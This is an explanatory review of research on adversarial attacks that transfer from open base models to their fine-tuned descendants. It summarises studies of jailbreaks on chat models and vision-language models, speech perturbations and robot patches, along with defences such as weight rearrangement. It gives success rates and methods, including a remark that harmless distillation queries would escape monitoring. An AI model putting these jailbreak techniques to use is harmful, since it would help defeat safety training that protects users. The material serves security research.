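The defence trained on perturbations from projected gradient descent, and most of the tests used a stronger version of the same attack. Other attacks that added small perturbations worked about equally well. The most effective of these varied the recording slightly at each step, for example by shifting or stretching it, and raised the average error rate by 2 points. None of the attacks changed the speech in a fundamentally different way.

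In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked Whisper by altering a recording's features and then resynthesising the speech from them. Several kinds of adversarial training almost completely protected Whisper from ordinary projected gradient descent, but the resynthesised speech still caused errors in about 70% of words. Nobody has tested TransferBreaker against this attack, and its training does not prepare a model for it.

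In all of Nafez and colleagues' attacks, the attacker alters the audio file itself and needs the complete recording and its correct transcript beforehand. This is realistic for someone uploading a recording, but not for someone trying to disrupt a live conversation. Playing the sound through a loudspeaker could weaken the perturbation, although Liao and colleagues' attack still caused errors in most words in a small test with three speakers.

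The main experiments cover three languages, each with about 30 hours of training data. In a smaller test with Finnish and Vietnamese, each with less than three hours of recordings, attacks on undefended Whisper models produced error rates of about 95%, and the defence reduced these to 26% and 35%. Three languages is a small sample, but the results are so consistent that the attack and the defence are unlikely to depend on a peculiarity of one of them.

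The study doesn't test targeted attacks. Nafez and colleagues point out that a model that always writes the correct transcript can't write the attacker's sentence, but a defended model that gets a quarter of its words wrong offers no such guarantee. Past failures of targeted speech attacks are also weak evidence of safety. In Olivier and colleagues' experiments, recognisers pretrained on the same or similar unlabelled recordings as the surrogates wrote 50% to 81% of the attacker's chosen words. Most of these recognisers shared no weights with the surrogates. The figure was about 20% for two recognisers pretrained on different or more varied recordings, and 6% to 8% for those without this kind of pretraining.

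## Chat models fine-tuned from an open checkpoint

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets such a model to comply anyway. Unlike the attacks on images and recordings, a jailbreak usually has no perturbation budget, because the attacker can write anything. It also has to cause more than a mistake, because a model that replies with nonsense has not complied. This second difference makes jailbreaks similar to targeted attacks, which are harder to transfer.

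Some companies announce which open checkpoint they fine-tuned to make their chat product, and some methods can identify the base model from a fine-tuned model's answers with more than 90% accuracy. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Yu and Sakuma (2025) asked whether an attacker who has the base model can jailbreak the fine-tuned one with a zero-query attack. They first posted the study in December 2025, and a later revision changed one of the main results.

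### Forty fine-tuned models

Tan and colleagues took eight public chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and fully fine-tuned each one separately on five datasets: two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of mathematics problems. The starting models had all been through safety training, although Tan and colleagues call them "pretrained". After fine-tuning, the models still refused nearly every harmful request that came without a jailbreak.

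The study's transfer rate is

(1/N) × Σ J_base(x) × J_tuned(x), summed over N harmful requests

where x is the jailbreak prompt made for a request, and J is 1 if another language model judges the answer harmful and 0 if it doesn't. A prompt therefore counts only if both the base and the fine-tuned model fail. Requests for which the attack failed on the base stay in the denominator, so the transfer rate can't exceed the attack's success rate on the base.

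On the main set of 100 requests, a standard automatic attack on the base model transferred to the fine-tuned models 9% to 40% of the time, depending on the base. With white-box access to the fine-tuned model, the same attack succeeded 30% to 70% of the time. Tan and colleagues' method, which uses only the base model and other models fine-tuned from it, transferred 63% to 89% of the time. The table gives results for a second set of requests, HarmBench, averaged over the five fine-tuned versions of each base.

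| Base model | Standard attack on the base | Standard attack on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B jointly | Standard attack on the fine-tuned model (white-box) | Guided attack on the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25% | 38% | 49% | 74% |
| Llama 2 13B | 12% | 1% | 27% | 70% |
| Llama 3 8B | 24% | 2% | 70% | 67% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 25% | 24% | 65% | 88% |
| Qwen 7B | 17% | 11% | 57% | 73% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31% | 3% | 62% | 84% |
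| Gemma 7B | 16% | 11% | 42% | 54% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 41% | 21% | 69% | 78% |

The standard attack worked on the base models 55% of the time, on average. Its average transfer rate was 24%, so about 44% of the prompts that worked on a base model also worked on its fine-tuned versions. The guided attack worked on the base models 95% of the time, and 77% of those successful prompts also worked on the fine-tuned versions. Its transfer rate was three times as high about equally because more prompts worked on the base models and because a larger share of those prompts transferred.

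The guided attack beat the white-box attack for seven of the eight bases. This shows that the standard attack is far from the white-box worst case, not that the base's weights are more useful than the target's own. Part of the guided attack's lead comes from its different search procedure. When Tan and colleagues ran it with the standard attack's search procedure on Llama 2 7B, its transfer rate fell from 70% to 57%, still well above the standard attack's 24%.

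An automatic judge can mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one, so two people read 50 of one fine-tuned model's answers that the judge had counted as successes. They found specific harmful content in 74%. The rest were vague or mostly role-play, and none were incoherent. If this sample is typical, counting only answers with specific harmful content would lower the success rates by about a quarter.

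### How well do unrelated base models work?

The table's second column of results comes from a joint attack that Tan and colleagues list among the methods needing no knowledge of the target's base. Its transfer rate against the descendants of Llama 2 7B was high, at 38%, or 40% on the main set of requests. But the attack was computed on Llama 2 7B itself and Vicuna 7B, a fine-tuned version of it, so these rates measure transfer between closely related models. The joint attack even beat the attack on the base alone, which suggests that adding a second related model helps, just as extra substitutes helped against Google's Magika.

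For the other seven bases, the joint attack serves as a control because its two surrogates are unrelated to them. Its average transfer rate was 10%, compared with 24% for the same kind of attack on the base from which the chat model was fine-tuned. The control had a slight advantage because it used two surrogates instead of one. The benefit of using the matching base varied by model and was about 28 percentage points for Qwen 2.5 but less than 2 for DeepSeek.

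The result for Llama 2 13B helps separate the effect of shared data from that of shared weights. Meta released Llama 2 13B and Llama 2 7B together and trained them on much the same data, but they have separate weights. The joint attack worked only 1% of the time on models fine-tuned from Llama 2 13B, so in this case shared training data without shared weights barely helped the attack transfer.

Tan and colleagues also tested their guided attack using a base other than the one the target model was fine-tuned from, and the results differ between the two versions of the study. In the first version, prompts made on Llama 2 7B worked on its descendants 54% to 69% of the time, while prompts made on five other bases, including Llama 2 13B, worked on them at most 4% of the time. In the revised version, many of the mismatched pairs had transfer rates above 60%. The matching base was still usually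 the best, but prompts made on Qwen 7B worked better on DeepSeek's descendants than on Qwen's own.

A change in the search procedure probably explains much of this. The first version used a procedure like the standard attack's, which tends to produce strings of word fragments that mean nothing to a person. The revised version produces readable text. A meaningless string may work because of details of one model's weights that only models fine-tuned from it share, whereas a readable prompt can work on any model that processes it in a similar way. If so, having the right base model is nearly essential for jailbreaks that use meaningless strings but only helpful for readable ones.

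### Similarity without shared weights

In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) tested 33 jailbreaks on 20 open models and found a similar difference between kinds of jailbreak. Prompts telling the model to play a character transferred far more often than requests hidden in a cipher. Across all jailbreaks, transfer was more likely when the two models represented harmless prompts in similar ways and when the jailbreak worked strongly on the first model.

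This correlation could have another cause, such as similar safety training. Angell and colleagues therefore made pairs of models more similar and checked whether transfer increased. They used distillation, training one model, the student, on another model's answers to harmless instructions. To preserve the student's safety training, they also trained it on its own refusals. The student was never trained on the other model's responses to harmful requests, and the two models shared no weights.

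Distilling one model into another raised their similarity in all three pairs tested. The largest increase, from 0.28 to 0.42, came from distilling a Gemma 2 model into Qwen 2.5 14B, on a scale where different models rarely score above 0.5. In the other two pairs, similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Transfer from the student to the imitated model also increased in all three pairs, both for existing jailbreaks and for new ones made on the student.

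This is good evidence that transfer does not require shared weights, but weaker evidence that similarity of representations, as the researchers measured it, causes transfer. Similarity rose sharply early in training and then levelled off, but transfer rates did not follow the same curve. The researchers suggest this is because they measured similarity at only one layer, while a jailbreak depends on the whole model. Distillation also makes the student's answers more like the teacher's, which could help an attacker in ways that measuring one layer would miss.

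Distilling Llama 3 8B into a 3-billion-weight model from the same family hardly changed how similar the two models were. The researchers attribute this to earlier training, because developers often distill small models from large ones or train both on the same data. Chat models with separate weights may therefore be more closely related than they appear, particularly if their developers trained them on answers from the same third model.

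An attacker who can't download a company's base model could use distillation to make a better surrogate. The attack would require queries, but they would all be harmless, so a company that looks only for harmful requests would not notice them.

A written jailbreak can transfer between models that don't represent text in exactly the same way. Every model receives the prompt as text, so the models' internal features don't need to have the same orientation. Gupta and colleagues built jailbreaks that instead alter a language model's internal features directly, and these worked on the attacked model but failed on others. Image-based jailbreaks may also lack the advantage of written prompts, because they pass through a component specific to each model, according to *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*.

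### Predicting which prompts will transfer

Tan and colleagues suspected that the base model's features reveal whether a jailbreak will survive fine-tuning. To test this, they made jailbreak prompts on a base model and recorded which ones also worked on its fine-tuned versions. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the base model's hidden states (its features at a given layer). If h is the list of features for a prompt, the probe predicts that the prompt will transfer when

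w · h + b > 0

where w and b are numbers learned from the recorded results. The probe never sees the fine-tuned model's weights.

The probe was right about 75% of the time, and 77% of the time for the last layer of Llama 2 7B. Guessing would score 50% if the test contained equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, as it did for a companion probe that predicted success on the base model. The first version of the study had reported 91%. In the revised version, the researchers tested the probes on fine-tuned models that were not used to train them, which is closer to a real attacker's position.

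Whether a prompt transfers therefore depends partly on how the base model processes it. But the probe may only detect how thoroughly a prompt defeats the base model's safety training. Angell and colleagues found that strong jailbreaks transfer more often even between unrelated models, and a strong jailbreak should also be more likely to keep working after the small changes that fine-tuning makes. A prompt that barely works on the base model could easily stop working, as barely successful image perturbations did.

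The guided attack favours prompts whose features lie further along w, and its success is some evidence that this direction affects transfer as well as predicting it. When the researchers gave this direction more weight, the transfer rate on one target rose from 56% to 66%. Two probes with curved boundaries predicted transfer slightly more accurately than the linear probe, at 81% and 83%, but attacks guided by them succeeded only 2% to 3% of the time. Tan and colleagues think these probes distort the arrangement of the features. A curved boundary also has no single direction that makes transfer more likely everywhere.

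The probes were more accurate in deeper layers, whereas Ban and Dong attacked the first layer of image models because early layers changed least during fine-tuning. When Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, no group of layers clearly remained stable. Their adaptation of Ban and Dong's attack to chat models had transfer rates of only 3% to 12% on HarmBench. An attack method that works on one kind of network may therefore be a poor test of another kind's inherited weaknesses.

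### LoRA, preference training and quantisation

Each of the 40 models was fine-tuned for only one pass, so they may have stayed unusually close to their bases. When Tan and colleagues varied the learning rate and the number of passes for one Llama 2 7B model, the guided attack's transfer rate hardly changed. They also tried other ways of adapting the eight bases. The table gives the guided attack's average transfer rate for models fine-tuned on one dataset of general instructions.

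| How the developer adapted the base | Average transfer rate |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 75% |
| LoRA | 77% |
| Full fine-tuning, then further preference training | 67% |
| Full fine-tuning, weights stored in 8 bits | 76% |
| Full fine-tuning, weights stored in 4 bits | 74% |

LoRA trained only 0.06% as many weights as full fine-tuning, yet the resulting models were barely more vulnerable. The difference was similarly small for image transformers under a strong attack. Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely, made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because it is meant to preserve a model's behaviour.

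Further preference training rewards a model for answers that people prefer, or that a model trained on people's choices scores highly. It lowered the transfer rate for all eight base models, by 5 to 13 points, so the reduction is probably real. But the training also penalized the model for moving far from its starting point, so the study doesn't show what heavier preference training, or training aimed specifically at jailbreaks, would achieve.

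The attack also worked on models with 70 billion weights, with average transfer rates of 59% for Llama 2 70B and 55% for Llama 3 70B. The researchers fine-tuned these models only with LoRA. Using full fine-tuning instead made little difference for the smaller models, but this may not hold at 70 billion weights.

An attacker who can also query the target succeeds more often. On the descendants of Llama 2 7B, training the probe on the target's own answers raised the guided attack's average success rate from 70% to 79%. Attacks built without querying the target already averaged 70%, so limiting the number of queries can't prevent most of the successful attacks.

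### An adapter trained as a defence

One result seems to contradict the findings above. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, made jailbreaks on Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 13B and tried them on LoRA-adapted versions of the same models. The success rate was zero for all three. They conclude that LoRA adaptation itself makes jailbreaks from the base model ineffective.

But the adapters in this test were Du and colleagues' defence, which they had trained for 40 passes to resist jailbreaks that end in an automatically generated string. The training is meant to make an attacker's search either get stuck on strings that don't work or succeed only with strings containing rare marker words that the defender can recognise. The comparison includes no adapter trained on ordinary data, so it can't separate the effect of LoRA from the effect of this training.

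The zeros in Du and colleagues' results probably come from the defensive training rather than from LoRA. Both studies used Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and both added LoRA matrices of the same size to the same parts of the network. When Tan and colleagues used ordinary training data, their guided attack transferred to the adapted models at rates of 79% and 82%. Du and colleagues used a different attack, but it appears to be one that Tan and colleagues also tested, and in those tests it transferred to fully fine-tuned versions of the same two models at rates of 29% and 34%. The zeros are therefore almost no evidence about ordinary fine-tuning.

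The zeros suggest that a small adapter can stop a base model's jailbreaks if its developer trains it for that purpose. But Du and colleagues seem to have used the same 100 harmful questions for training and testing, so the protection may be weaker on new ones. The defence is also specific to attacks that search for a string to add to the request. Du and colleagues don't claim that it stops jailbreaks written in ordinary language.

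Du and colleagues' success rate also leaves out jailbreaks that worked but contained a marker word. When attackers searched directly on the defended models, 124 of about 1,500 attempts (8%) produced harmful answers. The researchers could trace 109 of these, so their results table reports a success rate of 1%. (Their summary gives it as 0.01%, apparently by adding a percent sign to 0.01.) One attack succeeded in 91 of 300 attempts, but its reported success rate is zero because every string was traceable. Tracing may help a company find an attacker, but it doesn't prevent the harmful answer unless the company also blocks marked prompts.

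The zeros for jailbreaks made on the undefended base are probably real failures, because the attacker's search had no reason to use the marker words. The defense lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by only 0.7 and 1.5 percentage points for two of the models, but by 4.2 points for Vicuna 13B.

### Scrambling the base before fine-tuning

Tan and colleagues tested six existing defences against their guided attack, then proposed their own, PGP-Guard. The table gives transfer rates averaged over the eight base models.

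| Defence | Average transfer rate |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| Blocking prompts that look unlike normal text | 76% |
| Showing the model examples of refusals with each request | 70% |
| Reminding the model of its safety rules with each request | 70% |
| Adding 1,000 refusals to the fine-tuning data | 65% |
| Training the model to consider the user's intent | 60% |
| Circuit breakers (training that disrupts the features behind harmful answers) | 59% |
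| PGP-Guard | 26% |

The text filter blocked nothing because the guided attack's prompts are readable. It might do better against the meaningless strings of the standard attack.

With PGP-Guard, the developer secretly rearranges the base model's weights before fine-tuning, in a way that leaves its answers unchanged. Part of the method shuffles the order of the hidden units in each layer. Another part rescales the numbers that the model uses to decide which earlier words to attend to. The model multiplies pairs of such numbers, q and k, so multiplying one by a secret factor a and dividing the other by it changes nothing:

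(a × q) × (k / a) = q × k

Researchers developed these rearrangements to stop people from merging a model with others. Tan and colleagues argue that the rearrangements also break the link between the base and the models fine-tuned from it, because the features in an attacker's copy of the original base would be arranged differently from theirs.

This explanation can't be complete. Before fine-tuning, the rearranged model gives the same answer to every input as the original, so a jailbreak prompt must work equally well on both, as with Gupta and colleagues' rotated networks. Any protection must therefore arise during fine-tuning.

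Shuffling should not contribute, because training a shuffled network in the usual way produces the same result in shuffled order. Rescaling might, because it could make some parts of the model change much more during fine-tuning and carry it further from its base. If the stored weight is a times the original, a training step of size η changes the original weight by η/a, so with a = 0.1 the step is effectively ten times as large.

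The size of the effect is still puzzling. In the revised study, prompts made on unrelated bases often transferred to undefended models at rates above 60%. Prompts made on the right base worked only 16% to 34% of the time against models fine-tuned from a rearranged copy of it, even though these models should be at least as closely related to that base as the undefended models were to the unrelated ones. Perhaps the protected models refuse more requests in general, or have lost some ability to follow instructions. Testing them with prompts from unrelated bases would show whether the defence blocks only inherited jailbreaks or jailbreaks of every kind.

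The defence did little measured harm to the model's performance, though Tan and colleagues checked this only on Llama 2 7B. Accuracy on mathematics problems was 28.3% without the defence and 29.3% with it. The share of answers with valid syntax fell from 83.1% to 80.0% on one programming dataset and from 100% to 96.1% on another. Code with valid syntax can still be wrong, so these figures don't fully measure the effect on programming ability.

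An attacker who knows about the defence can rearrange the base with a random guess at the secret factors, fine-tune the result and use it as a surrogate. The best of ten guesses achieved an average transfer rate of only about 30% across three bases, and each guess took about 12 hours of GPU time. But the researchers tried the guesses one at a time and did not test prompts made to work on several rearranged copies at once, the approach that overcame Magika's secret seed.

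## Vision-language models, where a shared start was often not enough

Many chat models now accept images as well as text. An attacker can alter an image to try to make the model comply with any harmful request that comes with it. In the main study of whether these image jailbreaks transfer, they mostly did not, even between models with the same starting weights. By contrast, written jailbreaks and adversarial images for classifiers often do transfer.

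### How a picture reaches the language model

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures in ordinary text. The usual design has three parts. A vision encoder, such as CLIP, turns the picture into features. A language model, such as Llama or Vicuna, writes the answer. Between them sits a connector, a small network that converts the encoder's features into the kind of number lists that the language model uses for words. If v is the encoder, c the connector and x the picture, the language model receives

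c(v(x)), together with the words of the question

Developers often take a public image encoder and a public language model, add a connector with random weights, and train the combination on pictures paired with questions and answers. Two models can therefore share an encoder, a language model or both, but have separately trained connectors. If two teams each join CLIP to Vicuna, their models start with nearly all the same weights, but the connectors may convert CLIP's features into quite different inputs for Vicuna.

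### Forty models and almost no transfer

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open models, 18 of which they built themselves. They mainly used Prismatic, a family of models that combine different encoders and language models, so they could compare models that shared one part.

The researchers looked for a single image that would make a model comply with many different harmful requests. They adjusted the image by gradient descent, with no limit on the size of the perturbation, until the attacked model was likely to give the harmful answers in a training set. They then tested the image on new requests. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful to someone with bad intentions), and the researchers rescaled the ratings to 0–100%. A score of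 87.5% therefore means an average rating of 4.5, not a transfer rate of 87.5%.

They attacked 30 models one at a time, making an adversarial image for each. The image always worked on the model it was made for, usually within 500 optimization steps, whether or not the language model had been through safety training. It had little or no effect on any other model, including those with the same encoder or the same language model.

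Attacking eight different models jointly didn't help either. The resulting image worked on all eight and took about as many steps to make as an image for one model, but it failed on every model outside the group. Extra substitutes had helped a great deal against Google's Magika, but those substitutes were all near copies of the target.

Some earlier studies had reported successful transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined an example from one of them, in which a jailbreak image had apparently made a model write a fake news story about a politician. When they sent the same request without the image, the model wrote nearly the same story. The earlier study had counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, and it gave no success rates for the same models without the attack.

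### Close relatives

The researchers then looked for conditions under which image jailbreaks do transfer. They attacked a model built from CLIP and Vicuna and tested the resulting image on close relatives, which all started from the same encoder, language model and random connector weights. The table gives approximate scores. The score on the attacked model itself was about 87.5%.

| How the target's training differed | Score without the attack | Score with the attack |
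|---|---|---|
| One or two extra datasets | 15% | 40% to 60% |
| Three passes through the data instead of one | 30% | 40% |
| Two training stages instead of one | not stated | no transfer |

Extra data weakened the attack but did not stop it. If a direct attack would also have raised these targets to 87.5%, between a third and three-fifths of the effect transferred.

The second row comes from a test on successive checkpoints of one model. The researchers optimised an image to jailbreak the model after one pass through its training data, then tested it after 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 passes. The jailbreak's effect faded as training continued, even though the later checkpoints came directly from the attacked model and were trained on no new data. By the third pass, the score was only 10 points above its level without an attack, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that success rates can vary by about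 that much because the models' answers are partly random. By contrast, fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of data barely protected speech recognisers from attacks on their base model, but those attacks only had to garble a transcript.

In the third row, one-stage training means that the connector and the language model learn together from the beginning. In two-stage training, the connector first learns alone while the language model stays fixed, and then both learn together. Two-stage training therefore has much the same effect as starting the joint training with a different connector. Schaeffer and colleagues take the complete failure of transfer here as strong evidence that the way picture features enter the language model is critical.

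The final experiment used nine related models: the original one-stage model, four later checkpoints, three models with extra data and the two-stage model. Each time, one model served as the target, and the attack was run jointly on one, two or all eight of the others as surrogates. Transfer improved with more surrogates. With all eight, the score came close to its maximum for every target except the two-stage model, on which the attack still had no effect.

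These were unusually favourable conditions for an attacker. When the target had made two passes through the data, for example, the eight surrogates included checkpoints from both before and after that point. An outsider would not have a company's intermediate checkpoints. They could fine-tune their own surrogates from the same public model, but the two-stage result suggests that even many of these may be useless if their connectors differ from the target's in the wrong way.

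### Why image jailbreaks fail to transfer

Gupta and colleagues looked for where vision-language models diverge. They showed the same pictures to several models and compared the features at three places. Just after the connector, no two models had similar features. In the last layer of the language model, the features were very similar again if the models shared that language model.

They then bypassed the encoder and connector by directly altering the features entering the language model. These attacks did transfer to other models. Attacks on internal features also transferred well among the 13 fine-tuned versions of one Llama model that they had found to be similar, often working as well on another version as on the one attacked. Both results suggest that the connector is the main obstacle to transfer.

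A shared start may help connectors so little because a new connector starts from random weights. Neyshabur and colleagues found that image classifiers with the same starting weights stay close only if those weights were pretrained, so even two connectors that begin identically can end up far apart. The connectors of the models with extra data probably stayed closer together than those of the one-stage and two-stage models, because they had at least gone through the same kind of training from the first step.

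Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts on a language model like a direct change to its features, whereas text is actual input that every model receives in the same form. In their tests, text jailbreaks made on two Prismatic models transferred to 14 others at rates from 0 to 100%, with some sign of higher rates between models that shared a language model. Sharing an encoder made little or no difference.

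The comparison between images and internal features is limited because both models still receive the same picture. As with the rotated networks, two models that answered every picture identically would share every image jailbreak. So when a jailbreak fails to transfer, the models must respond differently to the strange images these attacks produce, even though they respond alike to ordinary photographs.

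Schaeffer and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that the attacker has too much freedom. A typical automatic jailbreak adds about 20 word fragments from a vocabulary of at most 160,000, so the number of possibilities is at most

160,000²⁰ ≈ 10¹⁰⁴

A 512 by 512 pixel image has 786,432 colour values with 256 levels each, so there are about 10 to the power of 1.9 million possible images. Among so many, the search can easily find one that exploits a peculiarity of the attacked model. This freedom can't fully explain why attacks often fail to transfer, since attackers of image classifiers also adjust every pixel and often achieve transfer. But those attackers usually have a small perturbation budget, which rules out most images.

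### Image jailbreaks between unrelated models

Later work supports the idea that giving the image search too much freedom hurts transfer. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) restricted the kinds of image the search could produce and changed its objective. They made one image on Qwen2-VL 7B and tested it on five other open models, each with its own training. The table gives average success rates across the five, as judged by a language model.

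| Set of harmful requests | No attack | Two earlier image attacks | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 41% | 41% and 20% | 71% |
| AdvBench | 6% | 6% and 5% | 52% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 35% | 28% and 22% | 59% |

The earlier attacks did no better than sending the request without an attack, and often did worse, which agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues' results. The new attack clearly transferred, although some of its success came from the wording that accompanied the image. In a separate test of AdvBench requests on four of the models, the wording alone succeeded 25% of the time. Adding an unrestricted image raised this to 30%, and adding a restricted one raised it to 58%, so most of the image's contribution came from the restrictions.

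The gain was smaller on three small or older commercial models (GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), where the average rose from 20% without an attack to 32%. The researchers left out the most harmful requests for these models, so the figures can't be compared directly with those for the open models.

Schaeffer and colleagues did not rule out transferable image jailbreaks, and they expected that a different search might find some. Their negative result is best read as a finding about one standard kind of attack, in which an image made on one model had any effect on another only if the two were very closely related.

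### Fine-tuning a finished model

A company that fine-tunes a public vision-language model usually starts with a connector that is already trained. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, studied this with two sizes of Qwen2-VL. They fine-tuned different parts of each model on about 3,900 examples meant to make it safer, then tested the fine-tuned models on adversarial images made with the public version. The table gives success rates. For the ordinary attack, the ranges cover both model sizes and four perturbation limits.

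| Parts that the developer fine-tuned | Ordinary attack on the base | Simulated Ensemble Attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% to 99% | nearly 100% for both sizes |
| Language model | 27% to 71% | 99% (small), 93% (large) |
| Language model and connector | 24% to 65% | 99% (small), 93% (large) |
| Language model and encoder | 0% | 97% (small), 89% (large) |
| All three | 0% | 96% (small), 87% (large) |

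The ordinary attack kept some of its effect as long as the encoder stayed fixed, and lost all of it once fine-tuning changed the encoder. By contrast, hardly any jailbreaks transferred between Prismatic models, even when they had the same encoder. The connectors probably explain the difference. Each Prismatic connector was trained from random weights, whereas the connectors here started from trained weights, and further training on a few thousand examples seems to have changed them little.

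Together, the two studies suggest that shared starting weights help an attacker only while later training preserves the features the attack depends on. An image jailbreak depends on both the encoder's features and the form in which the connector passes them on. A small change to either can break an attack that fits the base model's weights too closely.

To allow for the changes that fine-tuning is likely to make, the Simulated Ensemble Attack repeatedly varies the encoder's weights at random while making the adversarial image. This variation serves the same purpose as the noise that Xia and colleagues used against models fine-tuned from Segment Anything. On the larger Qwen2-VL model, after full fine-tuning, it raised the attack's success rate from 2% to 87%.

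These figures are hard to interpret because of how Wang and colleagues count successes. They count an attack as successful if the answer begins with a particular phrase of agreement and contains no refusal, but the attack includes a written instruction to begin with that phrase. A model could follow the instruction and then say nothing harmful. However, the instruction alone worked on only 2% of requests to the fully fine-tuned larger model, so the image must have mattered.

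A second experiment is more convincing because it used the image without the instruction. The researchers gave the same fine-tuned model text openings that tend to lead to offensive continuations. One automatic classifier flagged toxic content in 15% of the model's continuations without an attack, 8% to 11% with the ordinary attack's images and 58% with the new attack's image. So the ordinary attack also failed on this measure, and the new one also succeeded.

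The strict definition of success can also make a model look much safer than it is. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned only the language-model part of the larger model, using general-purpose data, the model failed to refuse 45% of harmful requests even without an attack, compared with 0.4% for the base model. Ordinary adversarial images raised that rate to between 76% and 91%, but they produced the attacker's chosen phrase, as the strict definition requires, only 4% to 35% of the time.

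Images from the Simulated Ensemble Attack transferred poorly to GPT-4o and even to Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation of the base model's family, so having the right base model seems to matter a great deal for this attack. But Cui and colleagues' attack, made on the same base, succeeded on Qwen2.5-VL 36% to 60% of the time, depending on the set of requests. The value of having the right base depends heavily on the kind of attack, as it does for written jailbreaks of fine-tuned chat models.

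### Robots controlled by related models

Some developers extend vision-language models to control robots. These models take a camera image and an instruction, and output movements. In *TRAP*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked models that also write out or sketch an intermediate plan before moving. The attacker places a printed patch on the table, where it might pass for a tablecloth. The patch changes the plan so that the robot does a different task, such as picking up a knife instead of a carrot.

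They tested in simulation whether patches transfer between related versions of two models. RT-1 in the table is a collection of robot recordings.

| Model | Version attacked | Version tested | Success on attacked version | Success on tested version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct | Fine-tuned on RT-1 | Pretrained, without the RT-1 fine-tuning | 48% | 18% |
| InstructVLA | Without information about the robot's own state | With that information | 33% | 9% |

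Patches of random noise succeeded about 1% of the time on MolmoAct and 3% on InstructVLA, so some of the effect transferred. The effect on InstructVLA was weak, and the robot's path under the transferred patch was on average closer to the one the user wanted than to the one the attacker wanted.

Huang and colleagues present these results as a warning to anyone who privately fine-tunes a public robot model, but neither test reproduces that situation. In the MolmoAct test, the patch was transferred from the fine-tuned version to the pretrained one, whereas an outside attacker would do the reverse. The InstructVLA test compared versions with different inputs. The drop in attack success for MolmoAct may also overstate how much of the patch's effect was lost in transfer. An attack counts as successful only if the robot completes the attacker's task, and a model without the extra training might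 fail because it handles the objects less well, even when the patch misleads it completely.

*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) tested the more realistic direction. Patches made on the public robot model OpenVLA-7B made a fine-tuned version fail almost all of its tasks. They also transferred to four versions that the developers had fine-tuned, each on a different set of tasks. These patches only had to make the robot fail. Targeted attacks like those in *TRAP* usually transfer less well, which probably explains much of the contrast between the two papers' results.

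*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) found that an adversarial patch produced strong features in the vision encoder that resembled those of a robot. This may help explain why such patches survive fine-tuning for tasks the attacker knows nothing about. A model needs to locate its own robot arm in nearly every task, so fine-tuning is unlikely to change how it detects one.

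### Pictures that models misdescribe

An attacker may want a vision-language model to misread an image rather than break its rules. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered images so that several public CLIP encoders would give them the features of a different image or phrase. They then sent the altered images to six widely used models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. They used a standard, years-old attack, mostly with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

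In one test, researchers altered photographs of ten public figures so that each would pass for each of the others. The four models that would identify people failed to name the right person in 84% to 96% of cases, and named the person the attacker chose in 22% to 54%. In another test, researchers altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events to match the words "fake news". The models called the events fake in 38% (Claude Opus 4.6) to 100% (Gemini) of cases. The attack was less effective on pictures containing prominent text, which the models could often still read.

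These rates are far higher than those of ordinary image jailbreaks between open models. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to basic visual features shared by encoders with different architectures. The connector may also matter. To make a model misdescribe a picture, the attacker only has to give it the features of another ordinary picture. Every connector has learned to pass such features on correctly, and the language model then answers accurately based on them. A jailbreak image has to make the language model behave in ways its safety training discourages, which may require unusual features that each connector handles differently.

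The negative results for jailbreaks are therefore no reason to expect vision-language models to resist adversarial images in general. Zhang and colleagues' attack did not require the targets' weights or any knowledge of their architecture. Some of the companies may have trained their encoders on data much like CLIP's, or started from a public encoder, but shared weights are unlikely to explain why the attack worked on models from six developers.

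## Precautions for deployers who fine-tune open models

The programming-assistant company Cursor sells access to a coding model, Composer 2.5. Cursor says it built the model on Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot had published. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes a legal model trained in a similar way from a later Kimi model, K3. The Xinhua reporter 吴 (2026), in *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链*, writes that Cognition in the United States and Cosine in Britain also built their software-engineering products on Kimi models.

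An attacker who wants to fool a product built on a fine-tuned open model can download the base model. Further training may not reduce this risk much. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Cursor's own training used 85% of the model's computing budget, but compute is a poor measure of how much a model differs from its base. Nafez and colleagues found that speech recognisers fine-tuned on 1,000 hours of recordings were almost as vulnerable as those fine-tuned on 30.

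Most tests of possible precautions used image classifiers, so a simpler example is a company that builds a private filter for violent pictures, like the photo-sharing site's, and sells access to other websites. The company has to decide whether to hide its base model, how to train the finished model and how to test it.

### Can the company hide its base model?

Hiding which base model a deployer fine-tuned would be valuable if it stayed hidden. In Mamede and colleagues' tests of deepfake detectors, AutoAttack's perturbations transferred far more often between detectors built from the same checkpoint than between detectors that differed in both architecture and pretraining. But an attacker who doesn't know the base model can still attack several popular ones jointly.

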